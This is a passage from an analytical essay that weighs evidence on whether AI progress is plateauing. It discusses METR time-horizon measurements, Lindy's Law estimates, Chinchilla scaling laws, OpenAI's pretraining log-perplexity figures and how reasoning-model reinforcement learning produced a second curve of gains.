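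The theorem is that a product of a fixed number of factors with ceilings must have a ceiling, whatever the data look like. Ge and colleagues accept this, writing that the idea that "unless significant breakthroughs happen, progress will plateau" is built into their model. The open question is then whether a third technology will arrive, which can't be determined from METR's series.

The theorem also doesn't quite describe the fitted model. It assumes that every technology contributes to growth from the start and that growth only slows. In the fitted model, reasoning contributes nothing until it arrives, so its arrival can speed up growth. METR's shorter doubling time since 2023 is compatible with the fitted model but not with the steadily slowing growth in the theorem.

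### What later models showed

Ge and colleagues suggested checking the rival forecasts against new data. Their single logistic curve can be tested this way because a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, which in their curve fell on 6 June 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 two months later, and its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. A curve close to the data would have been below that level at the inflection point, so its ceiling would be at most about four and a half hours.

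The table gives METR's later results with the tasks behind them.

| Model | Published | 50% horizon | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Time Horizon 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | Time Horizon 1.0 |
| GPT-5 (new estimate) | January 2026 | about 3 hours | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | about 6 hours | Time Horizon 1.1 |
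| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week | November 2026 update |

Seven weeks before the paper came out, Claude Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon on the original tasks was slightly above the paper's implied ceiling. That alone was weak evidence against the ceiling, because the estimate's confidence interval extended down to 1 hour 49 minutes.

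GPT-5's horizon is about 1.3 times as long on the newer tasks, so the ceiling should be raised by the same factor, to about six hours, before comparing it with later models. That is half the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 but still within its interval of 5 to 66 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, reported that Claude Mythos Preview then reached the upper edge of METR's range, at roughly 16 hours. One high result could have been luck, but several in a row make a six-hour ceiling very unlikely.

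The growth model that includes both base and reasoning ability is harder to reject, since it allowed fast growth until mid-2026. If GPT-5's original time horizon doubled every 196 days, it would reach about 7 hours by early July 2026. Reasoning would then be near its inflection point, so further gains in reasoning could at most double the horizon, to around 15 hours, or about 19 on the newer tasks. Any growth left in base ability would raise that ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview doesn't clearly exceed the ceiling, but a model with a time horizon of a working week would.

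METR's own long-run trend also turned out too low. GPT-5's time horizon was about 3 hours on the newer tasks, and doubling every 196 days from there gives a little under 6 hours for February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that month was 12 hours. In April, Lee calculated that horizons would reach a 40-hour week some time in 2027 if they kept doubling every six or seven months.

The newest figures suggest that it happened sooner. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, adds further tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months. Those figures are second-hand and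 come from a different mix of tasks, so they are weaker evidence than a longer run on one set would be, but they show no levelling off after June 2026.

The update also covers work that is harder to mark automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come from one date, so it would take repeated measurements to show whether progress on such tasks is slow. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that success on companies' own research tasks is lower than METR's charts would suggest, though OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that it rose during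 2026.

### Why measurements above 16 hours are unreliable

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. The longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take people about 30 hours, and there are few of them. METR (2026) says most tasks in the original calculation took people 8 hours or less. Once a model completes some of the longest tasks, there are too few harder ones to measure the limit of its ability well.

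Joel Becker of METR told Lee that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was, as he recalled, about 14.5 hours, and that adding or removing one task could have changed it to 8 or 20. METR corrected a statistical mistake in its method in March 2026, and Lee's April article gives the estimate as 12 hours. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can spare a month.

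When the tasks become too easy, METR's time-horizon estimates keep rising and their confidence intervals widen, whereas scores on an ordinary test flatten. Above 16 hours on Time Horizon 1.1, a real plateau or acceleration would be hard to see.

Whether a plateau appears also depends on the success rate chosen. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* noted that the model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models'. Someone tracking the 80% horizon could have reported a plateau that month, even though the 50% horizon was at a record. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours. The change of tasks may explain some of that ninefold increase, but the apparent plateau lasted less than half a year.

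The scale itself is also in some doubt. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine that relationship and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Outside that range, METR's assumption is close to correct. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

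Nguyen and Fithian's statistical models predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's method did, with most of the improvement for AI models whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. The overall trend still held, and they do not dispute that the growth is exponential. They also estimated each AI model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the results almost matched METR's horizons.

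Nobody knows whether difficulty rises with length in the same way for 100-hour tasks as for shorter ones. If it rises steeply beyond 30 hours, METR's time horizons could level off while models improve as fast as before. If there is another range where difficulty barely rises, horizons could jump without much improvement in the models. Before treating a future bend in METR's chart as a change in AI progress, researchers would therefore need to check whether the difficulty of the tasks explains it.

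### Scott Alexander's reply and the Lindy argument

In May 2026 Scott Alexander, the author of the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered Ge and colleagues in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He agrees that every exponential ends but objects to the assumption that it will end just when someone analyses it. He compares their paper with two earlier series of forecasts. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates in various countries were about to flatten, and they kept falling. Official energy forecasts kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off, and it continued. (The essay attributes these to a "World Energy Organization". They come from the *World Energy Outlook*, which the International Energy Agency publishes.)

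Alexander chose these cases because the forecasts were wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often such forecasts fail without also counting the correct ones. Someone who predicted in 1976 that the airspeed record would stop rising would have been right for fifty years, and so would someone who predicted in 2005 that processor clock speeds would stop rising quickly. Alexander is also a little unfair to Ge and colleagues, who presented a levelling off as a possibility and said they were not making a rigorous forecast.

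More generally, he recommends using Lindy's Law when there is no good model of the process. Under this rule, something will probably last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current run of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years long, and gives a 22% chance that it will end within two years.

The figure follows from one assumption, that we are observing the trend at a random point in its life. Suppose it has lasted t years so far and u is the fraction of its total life that has passed. Its total life is then t/u. It will last at least s more years if t/u is at least t + s, which is the same as saying that u is at most t/(t + s). If u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the probability of that is t/(t + s). The probability that the trend ends within s years is therefore

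P = s / (t + s)

With t = 7 and s = 2, P is 2/9, or 22%.

Setting P to one half gives s = t, so the median is seven more years. Alexander also says that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but the average under this formula is infinite, because very long runs remain too likely. Squaring the chance of survival, to (t/(t + s))², makes the average seven more years, but it also raises the chance of an end within two years to 40% and lowers the median to 2.9 years. The 22% and the average of seven years therefore can't both be right.

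The result also depends on when the trend began. The table applies the formula from May 2026 with several possible starting points.

| Start of the trend | Years so far | Chance of an end within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, when neural networks took over image recognition | 14 | 13% |
| 2017, Alexander's date for GPT-1 | 9 | 18% |
| 2019, his date for the start of the scaling era | 7 | 22% |
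| 2023, the start of METR's steeper trend | 3 | 40% |
| September 2024, the release of o1-preview | 1.7 | 55% |

Alexander says time should be counted from when the trend last changed shape. METR's horizons have doubled faster since 2023, so his rule seems to support 40% rather than 22%. But the 40% covers any change of shape, and the last change was an acceleration, so the chance of a plateau would be only part of it.

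The assumption that people examine a trend at a random moment is also doubtful. They write about a trend when it has become dramatic or expensive, which may be more likely late in the trend than early.

AI Impacts found that periods of progress lasted 20 years on average in the series it examined for past technologies. If such periods ended at random at a constant rate, the chance of one ending within any two years would be about 10%, however long it had already lasted. This is another rough starting point, since those technologies may not resemble AI. But 10% is about as defensible as 22% or 40%, so we can infer little from how long AI progress has lasted about whether it will plateau within two years.

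## Whether pretraining reached a plateau between 2023 and 2025

Time horizons and test scores measure finished models, so they can't show whether one stage of training has stopped contributing. Many people argued in 2024 and 2025 that pretraining had stopped contributing. The most direct evidence would have been log-perplexity (lower is better), but outsiders had no such figures for the leading companies' models until OpenAI published its own in November 2026. In those figures, log-perplexity improved little overall from GPT-4 to the end of 2025, then fell steeply. People now disagree mostly about the cause.

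### Scaling laws

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* they fitted a formula to the results, which people now call the Chinchilla formula after a model the team built to test it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is log-perplexity. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the pieces of text it trains on. E is the loss that remains however large the model is and however much text it trains on. The last two terms make up the reducible loss, the part that a bigger model and more text can remove. Each is a power law, meaning that it shrinks by the same proportion whenever N or D grows by the same factor. The team estimated E at 1.69, A at 406, B at 411, α at 0.34 and β at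 0.28.

Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. With a fixed amount of computation, C, a larger model therefore has to make do with less text. The best split is the one where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. If developers keep to that split as C grows, both terms shrink at the same rate, and the reducible loss is proportional to

C^(−αβ/(α + β)) = C^(−0.154)

Ten times as much computation multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.154), or 0.70, which removes about 30% of it. The table starts from a reducible loss of 0.25, roughly what the formula gives for Chinchilla.

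| Computation | Reducible loss | Log-perplexity | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 1.940 | – |
| 10 | 0.176 | 1.866 | 0.074 |
| 100 | 0.123 | 1.813 | 0.052 |
| 1,000 | 0.087 | 1.777 | 0.037 |
| 10,000 | 0.061 | 1.751 | 0.026 |

The fourth tenfold increase takes 1,000 times as much extra computation as the first but lowers log-perplexity by only about a third as much. Returns diminish from the first step, but the formula does not describe an S-curve, because it has no slow start and no inflection point. Equal gains from each new generation of models would exceed what scaling laws predict.

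Pretraining would therefore have reached a plateau only if the reducible loss fell by much less than 30% for each tenfold increase in computation. Shrinking gains alone wouldn't be enough. To check this, we'd need to know how much computation each model used, because a chart of loss against time would also go flat if a developer stopped adding computation.

We'd also need to know the floor, which is hard to estimate. When researchers at Epoch AI re-fitted DeepMind's data in 2024, they got a floor of 1.82 instead of DeepMind's 1.69. Their exponents imply that using ten times as much computation removes 34% of the reducible loss.

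### The claim that pretraining had stalled

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long criticized the idea that larger language models will lead to reliable AI. In April 2024, thirteen months after GPT-4 came out, he published *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, an argument based on test scores. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, he found huge jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but only a small one from GPT-4 to the newest version of GPT-4 Turbo. He acknowledged that MMLU scores had little room left to rise, so he also plotted results on Connections, a New York Times word puzzle on which models were still far behind good human players, and found a similar pattern.

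The weak point in the case for a plateau is GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI charged much less for it than for GPT-4, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI used far more computation to train it, so its scores couldn't show what more computation would do. Marcus suspected that it was a failed attempt at GPT-5 but gave no evidence. He also observed that five to seven models from various developers had reached GPT-4's level and none was clearly ahead. This is more interesting because it doesn't depend on one company, but the same pattern would appear if rivals were catching up with a leader that hadn't yet released its next large model.

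In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and Bloomberg reported that new models at Google and Anthropic were also falling short of expectations. That month, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had levelled off. He had been one of the main advocates of scaling, so people took the remark seriously.

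The reports relied largely on unnamed sources and gave no figures for loss or computation. So we can't tell from them whether Orion did worse than the scaling law predicted, or did about as well as predicted and disappointed people who had hoped for another GPT-4. Only the first would be evidence that pretraining had reached a plateau.

### Whether text was running out

In December 2024, Sutskever predicted at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, that pretraining as people then practised it would end. He said that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to supply training data, and he compared data to a fossil fuel.

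The Chinchilla formula makes this argument precise. If the number of training tokens, D, can't grow, the term B/D^β can't shrink and becomes part of the minimum loss. For Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the data term is 0.163 and the parameter term is 0.083. Without more text, even an infinitely large model could therefore remove only about a third of the reducible loss.

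But developers weren't obviously close to that point in 2024. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that year that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion), and that developers would have used all of it between 2026 and 2032. Meta had just trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. Under the Chinchilla formula, the best amount of text grows roughly as C^0.55, where C is the computation used in training, so twenty times as much text would be enough for about 240 times as much computation. Developers can also reuse text. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over a dataset were almost as good as the same amount of new text.

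The formula also treats all tokens as equal, which they aren't. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much improvements in training text had helped models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. They trained models using combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. By 2025, better data had reduced the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes had reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

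If that holds for large models, developers can keep improving their data after the supply of new text slows down. But it might not hold. Patel and Han's largest training runs used 10^19 operations, nearly 60,000 times fewer than Chinchilla's. A run that small needs only a few billion tokens, so the researchers could choose the best text freely. A developer that already needs most of the existing good text has much less to gain from filtering. Some of the improvement in the public collections also came from gathering more of the web, and Sutskever expected that part of the supply to run out.

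The data-shortage argument is sound in principle, but it explains the period from 2023 to 2025 poorly. By Epoch AI's estimate, plenty of text remained, and a shortage that began in 2023 should have worsened by 2026, yet pretraining sped up that year.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and described it as its largest model. Reviewers mostly found it slightly better than GPT-4o at many tasks but much better at only a few. By OpenAI's own figures, it solved 37% of the problems on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, against 9% for GPT-4o. That gain would have been impressive a year earlier, but o3-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI had released the month before, solved 87%.

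OpenAI also charged developers $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5, thirty times the price of GPT-4o, and stopped offering them the model in July. The high price was a good reason to stop selling it, but doesn't show that pretraining had stopped working. GPT-4.5 improved on older models at great expense, much as the scaling law predicts, while reasoning training produced larger gains in mathematics and programming for less money.

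GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Because of its name, many people expected a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and when they didn't see one, some took it as proof that scaling had failed. Epoch AI estimated the next month that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. It thought that OpenAI was getting more improvement from reasoning training than from pretraining, and that OpenAI would have needed more time and computing power to apply the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5.

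Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI didn't scale up pretraining for GPT-5. If that's right, GPT-5 is not evidence about what happens when a developer does scale it up. The estimate is uncertain because OpenAI hasn't published how much computation it used to train either model, but it is consistent with OpenAI's log-perplexity figures.

### OpenAI's figures

The November 2026 release covers the base models (the models after pretraining alone) behind 13 OpenAI systems, starting with GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity on OpenAI's own code fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. One model, with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, began solving open mathematics problems that OpenAI had been giving its models for more than a year.

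*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes METR's analysis of these figures. METR fitted two connected straight lines to log-perplexity by release date, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The fitted line falls by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Even the slow rate overstates progress between 2023 and 2025, because it includes the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, a drop from 0.99 to 0.91. METR's line falls by 0.022 a year, or about 0.07 over the roughly 3.2 years from the launch of ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 in November 2022 to February 2026. The drop of 0.08 between the first two models was therefore about as large as the line's whole fall. This comparison is rough, because a fitted line needn't pass through either model. But Mowshowitz also sees little difference on the chart between GPT-4 and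 GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

The same arithmetic makes the 2026 rate look less extraordinary. Measured by release date, log-perplexity fell at more than 0.2 a year between ChatGPT and GPT-4, which came out less than four months apart. Release dates exaggerate the rate, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022. If we date GPT-3.5 to March 2022, when OpenAI offered the first models of that series, the rate was 0.08 a year, about half the 2026 rate. Either way, 2023 to 2025 looks like a slow period between two fast ones.

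GPT-4.5 was the one exception in the slow stretch. Mowshowitz points out that it scored about as well as GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. He dates the renewed improvement from GPT-5.3, so GPT-4.5 must have been better at predicting text than the GPT-5 models that followed it in 2025.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining had reached its limit. If it had, OpenAI would have stayed at its best result. Instead it went back to base models that scored worse, as we'd expect if it was saving computation for other things. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the figures in much the same way. He thinks pretraining kept working throughout but was boring, and that reasoning training and the software around the models got most of the attention.

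Log-perplexity mostly didn't keep falling steadily in OpenAI's released models, which counts as a plateau by the definition in the first section. Raschka is wrong if he means that it did. He would also like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would show whether the models from 2023 to 2025 fell short of the scaling law or just didn't use much more computation.

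### Whether the shape is a measurement artefact

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written about the economics of AI scaling, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's chart comes from how the company made its measurements. Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's view, doubts this explanation but thinks it is possible. The measurements could have produced that shape in several ways.

The first is a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o in May 2024, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Log-perplexity is an average per token. If, for example, the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and the log-perplexity of a model that predicts the code as well as before rises from 0.91 to about 0.96. The chart would then show no progress even if the model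 had improved by that amount.

This could explain some of the missing improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It couldn't explain why scores were still flat after GPT-4o, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. It also couldn't explain the fall in 2026, unless the newest models split code into more tokens than the previous ones. OpenAI could settle this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens.

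The dataset is also small, which OpenAI admits, according to Mowshowitz. Small samples are noisy, but every model was tested on the same code, so an unusually hard passage would have raised all the scores together. This noise probably affects the trend less than the individual scores.

A more serious problem is that OpenAI tested the models on code while changing what it trained them on. A model that has seen more code will predict code better, whether or not it has improved at anything else. Patel and Han refused to compare their models by loss on a fixed dataset for this reason. OpenAI itself left GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of the chart because their training data make their performance on code a poor guide to their general ability. Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from decisions such as how much code to include. If OpenAI greatly increased the share of code in 2026, the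 fall since February would exaggerate the general improvement.

Some outside evidence suggests that the low scores are not purely an artefact of training on code that resembles OpenAI's. A Japanese news item on HeadTopics, *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱*, reports that Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's dataset and got 0.819, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If such training were the only cause, it would be surprising for another company's model to reach the 2026 range. But HeadTopics is an aggregator, Microsoft may also have trained heavily on code, and Microsoft is not fully independent of OpenAI, its longtime partner.

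The mathematical results are evidence too, since they have little to do with predicting OpenAI's code. Pachocki reports that they began when the company switched to the model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Reasoning training surely contributed, so we can't attribute the results to pretraining alone.

### The unknown floor

The floor doesn't affect whether log-perplexity was flat, but it greatly affects how impressive the recovery was. The table below shows how much more effective compute each improvement would have needed if the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154 also applied to OpenAI's code. It may not, since the DeepMind team worked mostly with ordinary text, so the table only illustrates how sensitive the answer is to the floor.

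| Assumed floor | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (0.99 to 0.91) | GPT-4 to the mathematics model (0.91 to 0.76) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.3 | 2.2 times | 6.3 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 19 times |
| 0.6 | 4.5 times | 74 times |
| 0.65 | 5.7 times | 270 times |

If the floor were zero, OpenAI would have needed only about three times GPT-4's effective compute to get from 0.91 to 0.76, which would be little progress for more than three years of work. If the floor were 0.65, it would have needed 270 times GPT-4's effective compute. The floor can't be zero, and Pachocki must believe it is below 0.68, because he expects models to reach 0.68 to 0.70.

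Pachocki also expects that as models approach the floor, progress on this measure will appear to slow while each small gain brings a larger increase in ability. A future slowdown near 0.7 would therefore be hard to interpret, since it might mean that the floor is close, that the method is failing, or that developers have held back. The floor did not cause the slowdown between 2023 and 2025, because models have since gone well below 0.9.

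### Why pretraining slowed and then sped up

OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing. Automation played a smaller part, it says, though AI systems have already made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. (How much of the gain came from greater efficiency is a question for a later section.)

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment thread on LessWrong, gives a more detailed version that is less flattering to OpenAI. The author, who posts under that name, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then used two years of accumulated research and a large stock of new computing power all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud in similar terms, as two years of research coming together. It dates from around March 2026, close to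 the bend in METR's chart. The author puts GPT-6.2 Astra, or another model built on the same pretraining, five or six months later. Outside estimates of how long the largest training runs take are usually three or four months, so OpenAI would have had time for a few overlapping runs, each larger than the last.

The post criticises METR for not giving this as the default explanation. The explanation is a guess from public information, and the post doesn't present it as certain, but it accounts for most of what we know. It explains why OpenAI's releases stayed near GPT-4's level for so long and then improved suddenly. It also fits the reports from late 2024, because employees would be disappointed if their company was struggling to make large runs work.

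This account differs from the simpler idea that OpenAI chose to put its money elsewhere. If OpenAI tried to scale up and couldn't, the people who reported trouble in 2024 were right about the trouble and wrong only in treating it as a limit of the method. There may have been little trouble to report if OpenAI chose reasoning training because it was cheaper. The evidence supports each explanation in part. GPT-4.5 shows that OpenAI could train a better base model by early 2025, and its price shows why the company wouldn't want to build its products on a model that size. But in late 2024 the model had disappointed its developers, according to The Information, and OpenAI didn't clearly surpass it for more than a year.

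Results from other companies would help show whether the stall came from a limit of pretraining or from OpenAI's own difficulties, but none of its main rivals has published a comparable series. Their public statements suggest that the stall was not universal. In November 2025, before OpenAI's recovery, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind credited improved pretraining for much of the progress from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 and said that he saw no walls ahead. This is weak evidence, because he gave no figures and had a product to promote. Still, if pretraining itself had reached a plateau, Google should have stalled at about the same time.

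The plateau was probably real in OpenAI's released models, and it probably reflected how the company trained them more than what pretraining could do. The size of the change in 2026 is the least certain part, because of the code dataset and because METR's second line is based on few models.

If gw is right, the steep fall should not last, since OpenAI can use up two years of stored research only once. The average rate is then a better guide than either of METR's lines. Log-perplexity fell by 0.15 from GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 0.76 roughly three and a half years later, or 0.043 a year. At that rate, a further fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 1.4 years. It would take less than five months at METR's recent rate of 0.156 a year, and 2.7 years at the old rate of 0.022. OpenAI's next few base models should therefore show fairly soon whether 2026 was a period of catching up or the start of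 a faster trend.

### Whether scaling is meeting its limits now

Less than two weeks before OpenAI published its figures, a panel of experts convened by Stanford University had reached a gloomier view. The panel was part of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which assesses the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the 12-member panel, which included Peter Norvig and Sara Hooker. According to Constantin's summary, *Stanford AI100 report* (2026), the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but finds that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data and that computation for the most advanced models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

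The panel's view and OpenAI's chart need not conflict, because they are mostly about different things. The panel considers the inputs to scaling and whether the investment pays off, and it says of the industry as a whole that "AI is not yet paying its way". OpenAI's figures measure the results of scaling. Pretraining can keep lowering log-perplexity at a price that customers will never cover, much as rocket planes kept getting faster, beyond the speed of any aircraft people wanted to buy. GPT-4.5 was already a small example of pretraining gains that cost more than customers would pay.

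The claim about data is harder to reconcile with the progress in 2026. If a lack of good text were now holding pretraining back, we wouldn't expect the steepest improvement in three years, unless OpenAI had found other sources or was making much better use of what it had. Either is possible, and either would mean that the shortage can be postponed. The panel also finished its work before the new figures came out, and it warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

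Marcus has also changed the emphasis of his argument. In May 2026, after METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview, he wrote in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent advance probably came from adding symbolic tools, such as programs that run and check code, rather than from scaling models. This is plausible for Anthropic's model, whose pretraining loss is unknown. But it doesn't explain that spring's progress in general, because OpenAI's base models were improving quickly at the time, and a code interpreter can't lower log-perplexity.

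His 2024 article was more accurate than his critics tend to acknowledge. He noticed a slowdown after GPT-4, and OpenAI's own measurements later showed that its pretraining had slowed. But his inference that language models might be close to a limit depended on nothing else improving in the meantime. By the end of that year, reasoning models built on base models hardly better than GPT-4 were scoring far higher on mathematics and programming.

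## Whether reasoning models began a second curve

While OpenAI's base models barely improved at predicting text, its finished models improved a great deal. GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, are close together on OpenAI's chart of log-perplexity, but they score 126 and 153 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4o and later versions of GPT-4 added only about 3 of those 27 points in the first 18 months. The other 24 came after OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024.

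### How reasoning training works

Developers start with a pretrained model and give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics or code that has to pass tests. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the usual procedure. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers with their working, 16 in most of their experiments. A checker gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then compares each answer with its group:

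advantage = reward − average reward in the group

The training algorithm adjusts the model to make above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. Nobody grades the individual reasoning steps. The updated model then tries more problems.

| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
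| 1 | +0.94 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| 4 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0.38 |
| 8 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 15 | +0.06 | −0.94 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0 | – | 0 |

(Many developers also divide the advantages by their spread within the group, which changes the sizes but not the zeros.)

The table shows why this training tends to follow an S-curve on a fixed set of problems. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts in 85% of groups and learn nothing from those groups. It learns most when it succeeds about half the time, and it stops learning when it always succeeds. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) reports that groups with identical rewards strongly predict stalled training. Developers can restart progress by adding harder problems, as long as the model sometimes solves them.

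### Why longer working helps

Answers in which the model checks its results are right more often, so training makes checking more common. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. It will make no mistakes in only 37% of its attempts. If it learns to catch and fix nine out of ten mistakes, it will finish with none left uncorrected in 90% of them.

Log-perplexity wouldn't register this improvement, because it scores predictions one at a time, and OpenAI measured it before reinforcement learning had begun.

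Reinforcement learning also makes it worthwhile to let a model work for longer. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the model it probably came from. Reinforcement learning helped somewhat when both models wrote the same amount. It helped much more by letting the newer model make good use of about 30 times as much reasoning. In OpenAI's launch chart for o1, the model's AIME score similarly rose from roughly 20% to 80% with 100 times as much computation per answer.

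### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning tasks.

The researchers tried eight curves: a straight line, a line with at most one bend, a pair of separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and five curves that steepened continuously, from a slight logarithmic acceleration to a hyperbola. They fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured how well it predicted later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. They mainly compared errors over the six months after each cutoff. This is a fairer test than the one Ge and colleagues used for their S-curve.

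On the first three measures, the two separate lines did best. The line for reasoning models started higher and was about two to three times as steep as the other. Some of the steepening curves also did well on individual measures, so the study gives good evidence of acceleration but doesn't establish its exact form.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change. Epoch AI also suggests that developers had not trained for the test's conditions, in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools.

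Epoch AI warns that its other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers. WeirdML V2 also tests code that a program can score, which makes checkability alone a less convincing explanation for the acceleration. The acceleration may therefore not extend to all of mathematics and programming, and may depend on how closely a task resembles what developers train on. Ord similarly argues that benchmarks have become less representative of other skills because reinforcement learning improves only skills that companies care about and that have checkable rewards.

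Epoch AI updated the ECI part of the study with data up to 1 September 2026. The best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year, against 6 for other models. The fitted line for reasoning models starts at 137.3 in September 2024, when the line for other models had reached 132.6. At the older trend's rate, that 4.7-point jump would have taken about nine months.

For simplicity, Epoch AI counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the two rates mostly describe an earlier period and a later one. Anything else that changed in early 2025 could have contributed to the difference. DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison, because the Chinese company trained its reasoning model R1 from the base model of DeepSeek-V3. V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024 and R1 scored 139.7 less than a month later, a gain that would have taken about a year at the older rate. The extra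 training took little computation. For R1-Zero, an experimental version, Khatri and colleagues put reinforcement learning at 3.75% of the computation used in pretraining.

### A new S-curve or a steeper line

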